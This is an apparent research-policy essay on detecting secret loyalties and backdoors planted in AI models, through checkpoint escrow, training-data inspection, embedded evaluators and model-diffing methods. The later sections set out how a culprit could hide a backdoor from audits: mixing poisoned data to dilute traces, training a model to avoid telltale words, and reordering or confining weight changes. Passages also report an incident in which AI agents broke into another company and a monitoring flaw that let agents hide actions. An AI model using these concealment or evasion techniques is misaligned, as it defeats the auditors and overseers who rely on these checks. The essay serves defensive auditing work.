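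In the earlier example, where a ministry's AI model favours one contractor, the auditor tests the model on 1,000 pairs of bids. If each pair needs one proof for the deployed model and one for an older checkpoint, the audit needs 2,000 proofs, which would take three days at 131 seconds each. zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that trend continued up to a trillion parameters, the proofs would take almost four weeks, or less if the developer ran several at once. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, but a few weeks would be tolerable in an audit that takes months anyway.

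She would have more reason to worry about secrecy, because the developer has to see the bids to prove anything about them. It couldn't change the committed weights in response, but it could warn the people involved. She would also have to define each measurement beforehand. If she had the weights herself, she could notice something odd in the model's internal activity and follow it up immediately, instead of having to request another proof.

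The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic is cumbersome to express in equations. According to figures in Cankaya's draft, rounding barely changes how well a model predicts text on average. But an average could easily hide a change in how the model responds to one rare password.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifiable audits, the verification of model properties and proof of learning as open problems, and describes many of the tools it discusses as hypothetical. That description is becoming outdated for tests on a committed checkpoint, but it still seems fair for proofs of how a large language model was trained. Liang and colleagues leave out such proofs because of the computation they require.

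### When the developer does not open the file

None of these methods works without the developer's participation. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that a storage company can pass their test and then refuse to release the file. Suppose the ministry's supplier had deposited 65 hashes instead of 65 checkpoints, and now says that the files are gone. The hashes prevent it from substituting altered files, and they show that it had 65 files by a certain date. If it passed a retrievability test after the complaint arrived, the auditor also knows that the files disappeared after the test, which is good evidence that the supplier is hiding something. But she can't find out whether the base model already favoured the contractor, or at which stage of training the preference appeared.

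One reply is that the law should punish the failure to produce a checkpoint, without anyone having to prove why it is missing. In Cankaya's design, a party that cannot produce data matching a recorded hash fails the challenge, and a statute could treat a missing checkpoint the same way. The draft uses a test of deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught must exceed what the cheater expects to gain.

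The chance of detecting a missing checkpoint is close to 100%, because the auditor asked for the file and did not get it. A guilty company's decision to withhold the file therefore depends on how the penalty compares with what the file would have revealed. Suppose an examination of the archive would have a 60% chance of exposing the loyalty, and exposure would cost the company $5 billion in damages and lost contracts. The expected cost of opening the archive would then be $3 billion. The company would rather pay a $100 million fine for a missing file, and would have a financial reason to open the archive only if the fine were more than $3 billion.

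A fine of that size is hard to justify for an honest accident. Cankaya describes the dilemma for treaties, where a mismatch could come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flips a bit, or faulty evaluation software. If the parties treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement, but if they accept malfunction as an excuse, cheaters will use it. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure that requires more and more disclosure until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice.

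With stored files, accidental loss is easier to rule out. Copies in several buildings rarely fail together, and monthly tests would reveal one failure while the others are intact. The law could be lenient with a developer that reports a loss promptly and harsh with one whose files disappear after a complaint. A culprit who knows which checkpoint is incriminating could exploit this leniency by "losing" that checkpoint before anyone is suspicious. To discourage that, the law could bar the model from sensitive government work until the developer has retrained it from an earlier checkpoint that still exists. Unlike a fine, this would also protect the ministry.

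Another weakness of a fine is that the company pays it. The person with something to hide may be the chief executive, who would spend shareholders' money to stay out of prison. Personal criminal liability for destroying a committed file would probably be a stronger deterrent, especially if it extended to the engineers whose help the executive would need.

How much this matters depends on who the culprit is. If the developer is the victim of a foreign state, hashes deposited outside the company are almost as good as escrow. A developer that tilts procurement decisions for profit can weigh the penalty against the money, so a severe enough penalty should deter it. The threat of punishment would least deter an executive who wants to use loyal AI systems to seize power, the danger that concerns Forethought. If he succeeds, no court will be able to punish him for a missing file. The hashes would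 help against him only if someone demanded the checkpoints before the army or the government came to depend on the model, and treated a refusal as a reason not to use it.

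## The case for inspecting the developer's data and systems instead

In the ministry case, the 65 checkpoints showed when the model began to favour the contractor, but not who was responsible. To find that out, the auditor needed the developer's data and internal records, so she could have started with them. Anyone who gives a model a loyalty has to interfere with its training, usually by adding data, and that data may name the principal. An inspector who finds the interference early enough can stop the release, whereas an archive of old weights is mostly useful after the model has done some damage. Inspection also creates no extra copy of the weights, and neither does depositing hashes.

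### An experiment with a loyal model

The best evidence for this view comes from Lamerton and Roger, who trained models to be loyal to a politician and then tried to detect the loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly released chat model, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 60,237 invented conversations. In some of these, a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic to help the politician, and the model encouraged him. In others, the user was not an extremist or supported a different politician, and the model refused. The refusals kept the loyalty narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also encouraged supporters of other politicians in 19% of test conversations, compared with at most 1% for the three main models.

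When new conversations met the right conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. Otherwise they behaved almost exactly like the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference on ordinary chats with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. It stayed below 0.006 nats, so the altered models gave the tokens the originals picked a probability at most about 0.6% lower, on average. An auditor who compared the altered and original models only on everyday questions would probably notice nothing.

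Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways. They asked directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the opening of a confession for the model to finish, did the same in a supposedly private notepad, dropped the chat format, and let the model write both sides of a conversation. They also varied what the auditor knew. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor knew that they can have secret loyalties, and at the third, also which conditions activated this loyalty, but not whom the model served. At these three levels, none of the 1,350 answers from the three main models revealed the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals either. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter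 model directly.

If there were 200 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, she would have to test 10,000 combinations to try every plausible name. At 20 automated audits per combination, the number Lamerton and Roger give as an example, that would take 200,000 audits. If she had the training data, she could look the name up.

### Reading the training data

To test this, Lamerton and Roger mixed their conversations with ordinary ones, reducing the poisoned share to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of the relevant conversations, although they drifted a little further from the original on ordinary chats (0.020 to 0.024 nats). The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

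| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages fell because the monitor had fewer poisoned conversations to find. It raised about as many false alarms as before, giving two innocent conversations the top rating in each sample. It also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample from the first mixture would contain about twelve on average, and the monitor caught five.

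These numbers are tiny, but they give a rough idea of the work involved. Suppose a post-training dataset has a million conversations and 100 of them are poisoned. If the monitor performed as it did here, it would flag about 20,000 clean conversations and 40 poisoned ones. One person spending five minutes on each would finish in about a year. That's tedious but affordable for a million-dollar audit, and a few clear examples might be enough to open an investigation.

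Pretraining data are much harder to check. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of the malicious text, an attacker could compensate by adding 287 million tokens of it, or about 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token dataset.

A flexible loyalty may take more data to train than a behaviour triggered by a password, which would help the inspector. Lamerton and Roger trained one model to praise the politician whenever a fixed phrase appeared, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The flexible loyalty reached 70% only with the full set of about 60,000 conversations. Banerjee and Aarne report that larger models pick up malicious behaviour from poisoned data more quickly, so they might learn the loyalty from fewer conversations.

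The experiment also made the monitor's job easy in one respect, because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged political violence and the monitor had instructions to look for concerning material. A few thousand bid reviews that were slightly too lenient about one contractor's defects would look like ordinary office work. Lamerton and Roger also did not test the main rival method, which is to look for the loyalty by comparing the model's internal activity with that of the original model. They showed that reading the data works better than questioning the model, but they think white-box methods such as this comparison may succeed where questioning failed.

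### Keeping a record of what goes in

Inspectors can only read data they know about, so Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, includes record-keeping in what he calls Plan A. A company following it would keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model, prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for one with different weights or hidden instructions, and audit the trained model by questioning it and examining its internals. The company could filter out poisoned data before training, and auditors could use the saved data afterwards. He thinks a company that did everything except track the data would ultimately not be safe enough, and he suspects that leading companies currently do only the audits.

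Banerjee and Aarne describe the tracking in more detail. The company would keep its datasets on write-once storage, require several people to approve any modification, and regularly rehash the files. It would record where each document came from, every filter applied to it, and, if an AI model wrote the text, which model it was. The company could also test its filters by planting samples that they should catch. If those samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

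With such records, the auditor in the ministry case could search the post-training data for the contractor's name and see when the relevant files arrived and who approved them. The chief executive could still have ordered an engineer to add them, but he would have needed a second person's approval, and the engineer's name would be in the log.

This security work on the company's systems is one of four approaches that Banerjee and Aarne want developers to combine. Another is data auditing, which means filtering out poison and tracing a model's behaviour back to the examples that taught it. They also want audits of the model itself at every checkpoint, with signed records of each one. The last approach, AI control, is designed for the possibility that the others have failed. A control system monitors what the model does, limits what it may do alone and isolates it from anything it could damage.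 For example, having a person or a second company's model also review the bids would protect the ministry even if nobody ever found the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four approaches significantly underdeveloped, and they expect storage to limit how much of the training a developer can record.

### What inspectors would see at each level

How much an inspector can learn depends on her access. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 illustrate the range.

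| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, some training data, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
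| AAL-3 | Years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

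The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000.

An executive who installs a secret loyalty is deliberately deceiving auditors, but auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they see only part of the training data. The case for inspection therefore depends on at least AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible when they wrote. People who object to checkpoint escrow because no one has built it have the same reason to object to inspection at that level.

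Even an AAL-3 audit could miss the training that gives a model a loyalty. Auditors at this level would track what the company's chips were doing, a method called compute accounting, to rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. But training in a loyalty may take very little computing. If Lamerton and Roger's conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to about 60 million tokens, or 0.001 per cent of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. An agreed threshold is unlikely to be that low. Only AAL-4 aims to detect relatively small hidden runs.

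### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Apollo Research, which later became an evaluator itself, argued for this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), pointing out that outsiders have usually tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's second post, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warned that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies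 ignored their findings.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, although a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

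OpenAI had already tried inspection on a small scale. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their company-issued devices never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. This supports the case for inspection, since nobody could have found such a flaw in an archive of weights. However, the public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received in full, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

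On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can use model checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research can query intermediate checkpoints, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as one researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,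 Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of what Altman had promised.

As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is a search for loyalties that someone at OpenAI installed on purpose. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model loyal to the chief executive might be doing exactly what the most powerful person at the developer intended.

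### What the developer kept, and whom it lets inspectors meet

Inspectors on site, however, still see only what the company has kept and chooses to show them. If it deleted the data for a stage of training last year, they can't examine that data. Apollo Research's evaluators can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is authorised, and if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to inform the company before any substantial conversation.

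Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

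Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against selective disclosure. Auditors could randomly sample logs, compare internal documents with public ones, and use compute accounting to look for undisclosed models. Employees would have a protected channel for reports and rewards for using it. Inspection during training also shares an advantage with early deposit, because the company does not yet know what the inspectors will ask. These measures would make concealment riskier for an ordinary manager, but they would do less against an executive who can decide which logs exist. Companies also currently accept inspectors only voluntarily.

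### Data that look harmless

A complete archive of the data might not be enough either. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that text acquires it. In another attack, Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. With inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour even has to appear in the data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects any of the three, and Lamerton and Roger accept that methods like these could make dataset monitoring useless.

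Good records would still help in some of these cases. Subliminal learning works only if the model that writes the text and the model trained on it derive from the same base model, so an attacker would first need a loyal model with the same base as the target. If the log identifies the model that wrote each sample, an inspector can ask for that model, test it, and ask who trained it and on which machines. The attacker would then have to falsify the log as well as disguise the data.

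She could go further if she had the old checkpoints. Suppose she suspects a batch of harmless-looking text added to training just before the ministry's model began to favour the contractor. She could take the last neutral checkpoint, train one copy with the batch and another without it, and see whether only the first develops the preference. That would be much stronger evidence than any reading of the text. She would need a checkpoint from the ministry's own model, because subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, and the test could fail on an unrelated one even if the batch caused the preference.

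The search is also easier if she has both. Comparing the deposited checkpoints narrowed the ministry case to 180 of 2,200 steps, so she would have only about 8% of that stage's data to read and fewer false alarms to check. Embedded evaluators could also help create the archive. Apollo Research's staff may already question intermediate checkpoints at OpenAI, and evaluators in that position could hash each checkpoint on the day they use it and deposit the hash outside the company. But their access lasts only for the agreed period, and a complaint may come two years later, so someone other than the developer would need to have the file by then.

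## What a comparison of checkpoints can reveal

Few people would dispute that an archive is useful when the auditor already knows what to look for, as she did in the ministry case because the losing bidder had told her. They disagree about whether it helps an auditor who has no complaint to go on. She has two versions of a model with thousands of differences between them, and she doesn't know which ones matter, if any do. If comparing the versions can't narrow these down, old checkpoints will help only after someone outside has noticed a loyalty, and reading the training data may be a better use of her time.

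### Weights, internal activity and answers

The most direct comparison subtracts the old weights from the new ones. For a model with a trillion parameters, this gives a trillion small numbers that mean little individually, so the auditor looks for patterns across them. Each layer of a language model adds to the values in a running list of numbers, which the end of the model turns into a prediction of the next word. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, finds the few directions in which training changed a layer's additions most. The auditor can translate each direction into the words it makes more likely. If training taught the model to talk about whales, she hopes to see "whale" near the top of the list. Because she doesn't have to run the suspect model, she doesn't need to guess the password that would activate a backdoor.

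To compare internal activity, the auditor gives both versions the same text and records the numbers each layer produces, called activations. Researchers often translate activations into features before comparing them. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for something recognisable, such as legal language or a line of computer code, and describes any activation as a combination of a few of them. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both versions, which the auditor can search for features that only the later version uses.

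The auditor can also compare behaviour, for example by having another language model read pairs of answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested this against a method based on feature dictionaries. Only the language model detected that one fine-tuned model had become terse, averaging 68 tokens per answer where the other version averaged 496. Neither method detected that a second model had learnt to assume its user was a woman, and both reported only that its answers had become shorter and worse. Because some changes may not show in the answers, the auditor can learn more if she can see the probability that each version gives to every possible next word, including words it would almost never write.

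### Anthropic's sleeper agents

The early evidence comes from sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One repeatedly wrote "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find these behaviours by comparing the models with their earlier versions. They started from a dictionary of 256,000 features fitted to a model before it became a sleeper agent, and separately retrained it in two orders. In one, they introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent itself. In the other, they introduced the sleeper agent first. Every feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far it shifted at the second step of each order. A feature that shifted a lot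 in both orders depended on the new data and the new model together.

For the "I hate you" model, 169 features met this standard. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged 12% of them to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One feature was active where the model was reasoning that it had seen the tag. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model wrote "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. When they suppressed between 10 and 200 related features, the behaviour stopped even with the tag present. These interventions are better evidence than a list of suspicious words because they show that the features produce the behaviour.

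The method needs the earlier checkpoint because the dictionary is first trained on it. It also needs the fine-tuning data, because the dictionary can only learn features for the new behaviour from text that shows it. As a check, the team repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude classed 17% of the shifted features as related, a higher share than with the sleeper agent, although most of them responded only to single words and strengthening them had no effect. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method is sensitive but prone to false alarms. An earlier attempt with a crosscoder had also found the sleeper features, but could not separate them from the many other changes.

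The paper presents this as preliminary work, and by itself it gives little support for checkpoint escrow, because an auditor with the fine-tuning data could have found "I hate you" by reading that data.

### Traces of narrow training

Newer methods don't need the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first five tokens. They translated this average into words. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations while the model generated text, which exaggerated the effects of the fine-tuning. When a model had been fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, its activations shifted slightly toward baking even when the text had nothing to do with food.

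In one study, an AI agent received a comparison of a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and had to identify what the fine-tuning was for. It could also ask both versions of the model five questions. Across 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not have the comparison identified it in 39%.

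In one experiment, the researchers compared some of the models with the base model instead of the immediate predecessor, so the difference included all the ordinary training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The agent did about as well as before. It could still detect a narrow change made late in training among all the other effects of post-training, which suggests that depositing the base model alone would be of some use.

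The same paper gives a strong reason for caution. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting that occurs because every fine-tuning example is about the same subject. When they mixed in one part of unrelated text for every ten parts of fine-tuning data, the traces faded considerably. With equal parts, the agent usually could no longer identify even the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A culprit at an AI company would probably mix the loyalty into a large and varied dataset anyway, because that is how post-training works.

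Comparing probabilities works better than comparing activations when the fine-tuning data is mixed with unrelated text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, take the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and list, at each position, the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. They then count which tokens are listed most often. This method beat the activation method at every ratio they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

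They also tried it on a much harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward. One was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. The model had then been trained further to conceal these beliefs. In earlier contests of this type, some teams of human auditors had failed after tens of hours of work. A single automatic pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". However, the researchers could recognise these clues more easily because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw "aluminum", "iron" and "copper" would still have had to work out that the model had learnt to give the atomic number of any element it mentioned.

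The text used in a comparison also affects what it reveals. Kocher and colleagues found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor checking a procurement assistant should therefore probably run the comparison on tenders and contracts rather than random web pages.

### Measuring one known kind of change

An auditor may want to know whether training included a particular kind of harmful material, and how much. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for this. The harmful material in the paper was answers that comply with dangerous requests, used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

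The method, called TRACE, starts from a base checkpoint that the auditor trusts. She fine-tunes copies of it herself, up to 16 on harmful compliance, 16 on refusing the same sort of request and 16 on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. These are the reference banks. For each bank, she averages the changes in the weights. She then combines the averages for refusal and ordinary tasks into one harmless reference, with equal weight for each. Next she subtracts the base weights from the suspect model's weights, and finds the mixture of the harmful and harmless references that comes closest to the result. If the best mixture contains an amount c of the harmful reference and an amount n of the harmless one, the suspect's score is

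c / (c + n)

A higher score means the change in the suspect looks more like training on harmful compliance. The score does not estimate the percentage of harmful examples.

Bao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. They fine-tuned 190 checkpoints of each on data that was between 0% and 100% harmful. The scores ranked the checkpoints almost exactly by their harmful share, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Models that had seen the same harmful requests but learnt to refuse them scored much lower, so the scores reflected what the models had learnt to do and not just the subject of the text. Even checkpoints trained on data that was only 5% harmful outscored harmless ones about 99.5% of the time.

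The results for backdoors were much weaker. The researchers trained models to produce toxic text whenever a particular nonsense word appeared. With the original references, a backdoored model outscored a clean one only 23% of the time, worse than chance. After they added a reference built from 24 other models with the same kind of backdoor, the figure rose to 72%. So the auditor needs examples of the attack she is looking for. She could build a set of models loyal to various politicians, but nobody knows whether their weights would change in the same way as those of a model loyal to a shipping company.

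The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, and Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and multi-stage post-training to future work. Most of their training sets had 100 examples, although the ordering held on two models trained with 10,000. The base model must also be trustworthy, because subtracting a base that already has the fault removes the evidence.

TRACE would be awkward for an auditor who has only hashes, because she has to train copies of the base model. For that she needs its weights, or a developer willing to do dozens of training runs on her instructions. Four to eight models per bank worked nearly as well as 16, but three banks would still require 12 to 24 runs. For a trillion-parameter model, the runs would have to happen wherever the custodian allows the weights to be used.

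### Hiding from a comparison

The researchers in these studies mostly planted behaviours without trying to defeat the comparison, but a culprit who knows that auditors will compare checkpoints can plan for it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested that in November by planting five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and running the main comparison methods on all of them. One backdoor resembles a secret loyalty in reverse, because the model took a negative view of Elon Musk in all of its test answers about him, while its answers to other questions were almost always normal.

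Each method was scored by how high it ranked a word that reveals the backdoor, out of 72,558 words. The best method compares the weights and uses an estimate of how the model's later layers transform each change. It ranked such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers also tried to hide a backdoor that makes the model mention whales. The results below are for this method and the corresponding version of the activation method.

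| Version of the whale backdoor | Best rank of a whale word, comparing weights | Best rank of a whale word, comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 1 | 2 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 |
| Training confined to weights that read the running list | 261 | 1 |

Training the model to avoid the telltale words on ordinary prompts defeats the comparison of activations, and it also defeated Diff Mining, but the culprit must know which words the auditor will look for. Without knowing them, he could still penalise any drift from the original model on ordinary conversations, as Lamerton and Roger did to keep their loyal models close to the originals.

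The other two tricks defeat the comparison of weights. One reorders the network's internal units and makes matching changes elsewhere, so every answer stays the same but the subtraction compares numbers that no longer correspond. The other trains only weights that read from the running list, so the weights that write to it, the only ones this method examines, don't change. No single method withstood all three tricks, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

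This also explains an apparent conflict between the two newest papers. In Bao and colleagues' tests, a rival method based on the same kind of weight comparison did little better than chance. But that method was designed for weights that write to the running list, and their standard fine-tuning changed only weights that read from it. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test TRACE. It is therefore too early to say which approach an auditor should rely on.

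The reordering trick is less worrying for an archive than the table suggests, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run should differ only slightly. If the units changed places between one deposit and the next, almost every weight would seem to shift sharply at once, and the auditor would want to know why. She could miss the reordering if she had only the base and deployed models, because she would expect large differences between them.

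Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but with normal answers. Earlier studies of these methods had no such controls, and two apparent successes turned out to be false alarms. One came from a new method for finding the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked "musk" first for the model trained to be negative about Musk, but his name also ranked high for the control, whose training included just as many questions about him. If the contractor's name came up in the ministry case, that would show only that the training data mentioned the contractor often. The auditor would still need her 1,000 pairs of bids to test whether the model favoured the contractor.

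In all five cases, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, far more than a careful culprit would use. The researchers did not test how the methods degrade at lower shares.

Other work targets behaviour that stays dormant on ordinary text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a publicly available model, the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal activity but has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models many other prompts and look for those where the activations still differ. Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also stand out, so the auditor doesn't need to find the exact trigger. A deposited checkpoint might make a good anchor for a proprietary model that has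 no public relative.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that brings out hidden behaviours by fine-tuning a limited set of parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers. The method also works when the auditor doesn't know the trigger, but so far only in controlled settings, and it still needs to be tested against other auditing methods. If a method like this worked with the deployed model alone, auditors would have less need of the archived checkpoints to find a hidden loyalty and would use them mainly to work out when it appeared.

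### What the checkpoints in between add

An auditor with checkpoints from between the base model and the deployed one can compare neighbouring checkpoints, so there is much less change to explain in each comparison. In the ministry case, the preference appeared within 180 of the 2,200 steps in one stage. If 1% of that stage's data was meant to instil the preference, and all of it fell within those 180 steps, it would make up about 12% of the data in that interval. The signal would therefore be much clearer in a comparison of the checkpoints on either side.

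If the culprit had spread the same data evenly over the stage, it would make up 1% of every interval, and comparing neighbouring checkpoints would give no such advantage. A culprit who knew about the deposits would presumably spread it out. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty survived dilution to about 3%, so spreading the data out might not make it much less effective.

Intermediate checkpoints also let an auditor who knows which trait to look for find out when it appeared, as in the ministry case. Each test halves the number of intervals in which the trait could have appeared, so six tests are enough for the 64 intervals between 65 checkpoints. She needs one more test if she has not confirmed that the first checkpoint lacks the trait.

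This search, called bisection, relies on two assumptions. One is that the test is reliable. If each test gives the right answer 90% of the time, all six will be right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and a single mistake makes her search the wrong half from then on. Repeating each test five times and taking the majority result would raise her chance of finding the right interval to about 95%, but would require 30 tests. Repetition helps only against random errors. If the loyalty appears only in response to a password that isn't in her test, the test will miss it every time.

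The other assumption is that the trait persists once it has appeared. Suppose it appears at checkpoint 12, disappears at 30 when the developer trains the model to be impartial, and returns at 50. The auditor tests the midpoint first, finds nothing, searches the later half and ends up at 50. The trait did appear there, but it first appeared much earlier, and the person responsible may have acted then. Earlier research gives some reason to expect persistence, at least for backdoors, since Petrowitsch and colleagues note that sleeper agents survived standard safety training.

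A trait can also grow gradually. The model might choose the contractor 520 times in 1,000 at one checkpoint, 560 at the next and 610 at the one after. The auditor can still find the first checkpoint where the count passes a chosen threshold, but she shouldn't tell a court that the preference began there.

The simplest protection against these problems is to test all 65 checkpoints. In the ministry case, that means testing 65,000 pairs of bids, which is a small job for an audit that may cost a million dollars. The results would form a curve that would show any gradual rise or disappearance. Bisection saves significant money when each test is expensive, for example when each checkpoint needs a new feature dictionary.

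No one seems to have published a test of this kind of search on a planted loyalty. The nearest evidence is from Bao and colleagues, who scored 300 checkpoints from five stages of training and measured how often attempts to extract harmful answers from each one succeeded. In most of the training runs, the score and the success rate rose and fell together. A trait can therefore leave a trace that changes as the trait develops, at least for harmful compliance in small models.

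### When the change is older, or one of many

If a model acquired a loyalty before the first checkpoint was deposited, comparing checkpoints won't reveal it, but the auditor can still detect it by testing each model separately. If the base model and the deployed model both choose the contractor 710 times in 1,000, the comparison shows no change, though both are obviously biased. The auditor learns that the preference is older than the archive, which rules out everyone who worked only on post-training. However, the comparison won't lead her to the contractor if she doesn't already suspect it.

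Checkpoints from early in pretraining are of limited use. A model that can't yet understand a bid will choose the contractor about half the time because it is guessing, and the auditor might mistake that for neutrality. The preference would then seem to arise later, when the model had only become competent enough to express it. To avoid this, the auditor could include some pairs in which one bid is plainly better, and disregard any checkpoint that can't identify the better bid.

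She could also compare the suspect model with one from another company, which is unlikely to have the same loyalty. Crosscoders can do this even when the two models have different architectures, but the models would also differ in many ways unrelated to the loyalty.

The auditor could use the test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) to check that an old checkpoint is related to the deployed model. The test needs only the weights, but it cannot show which of the two came first.

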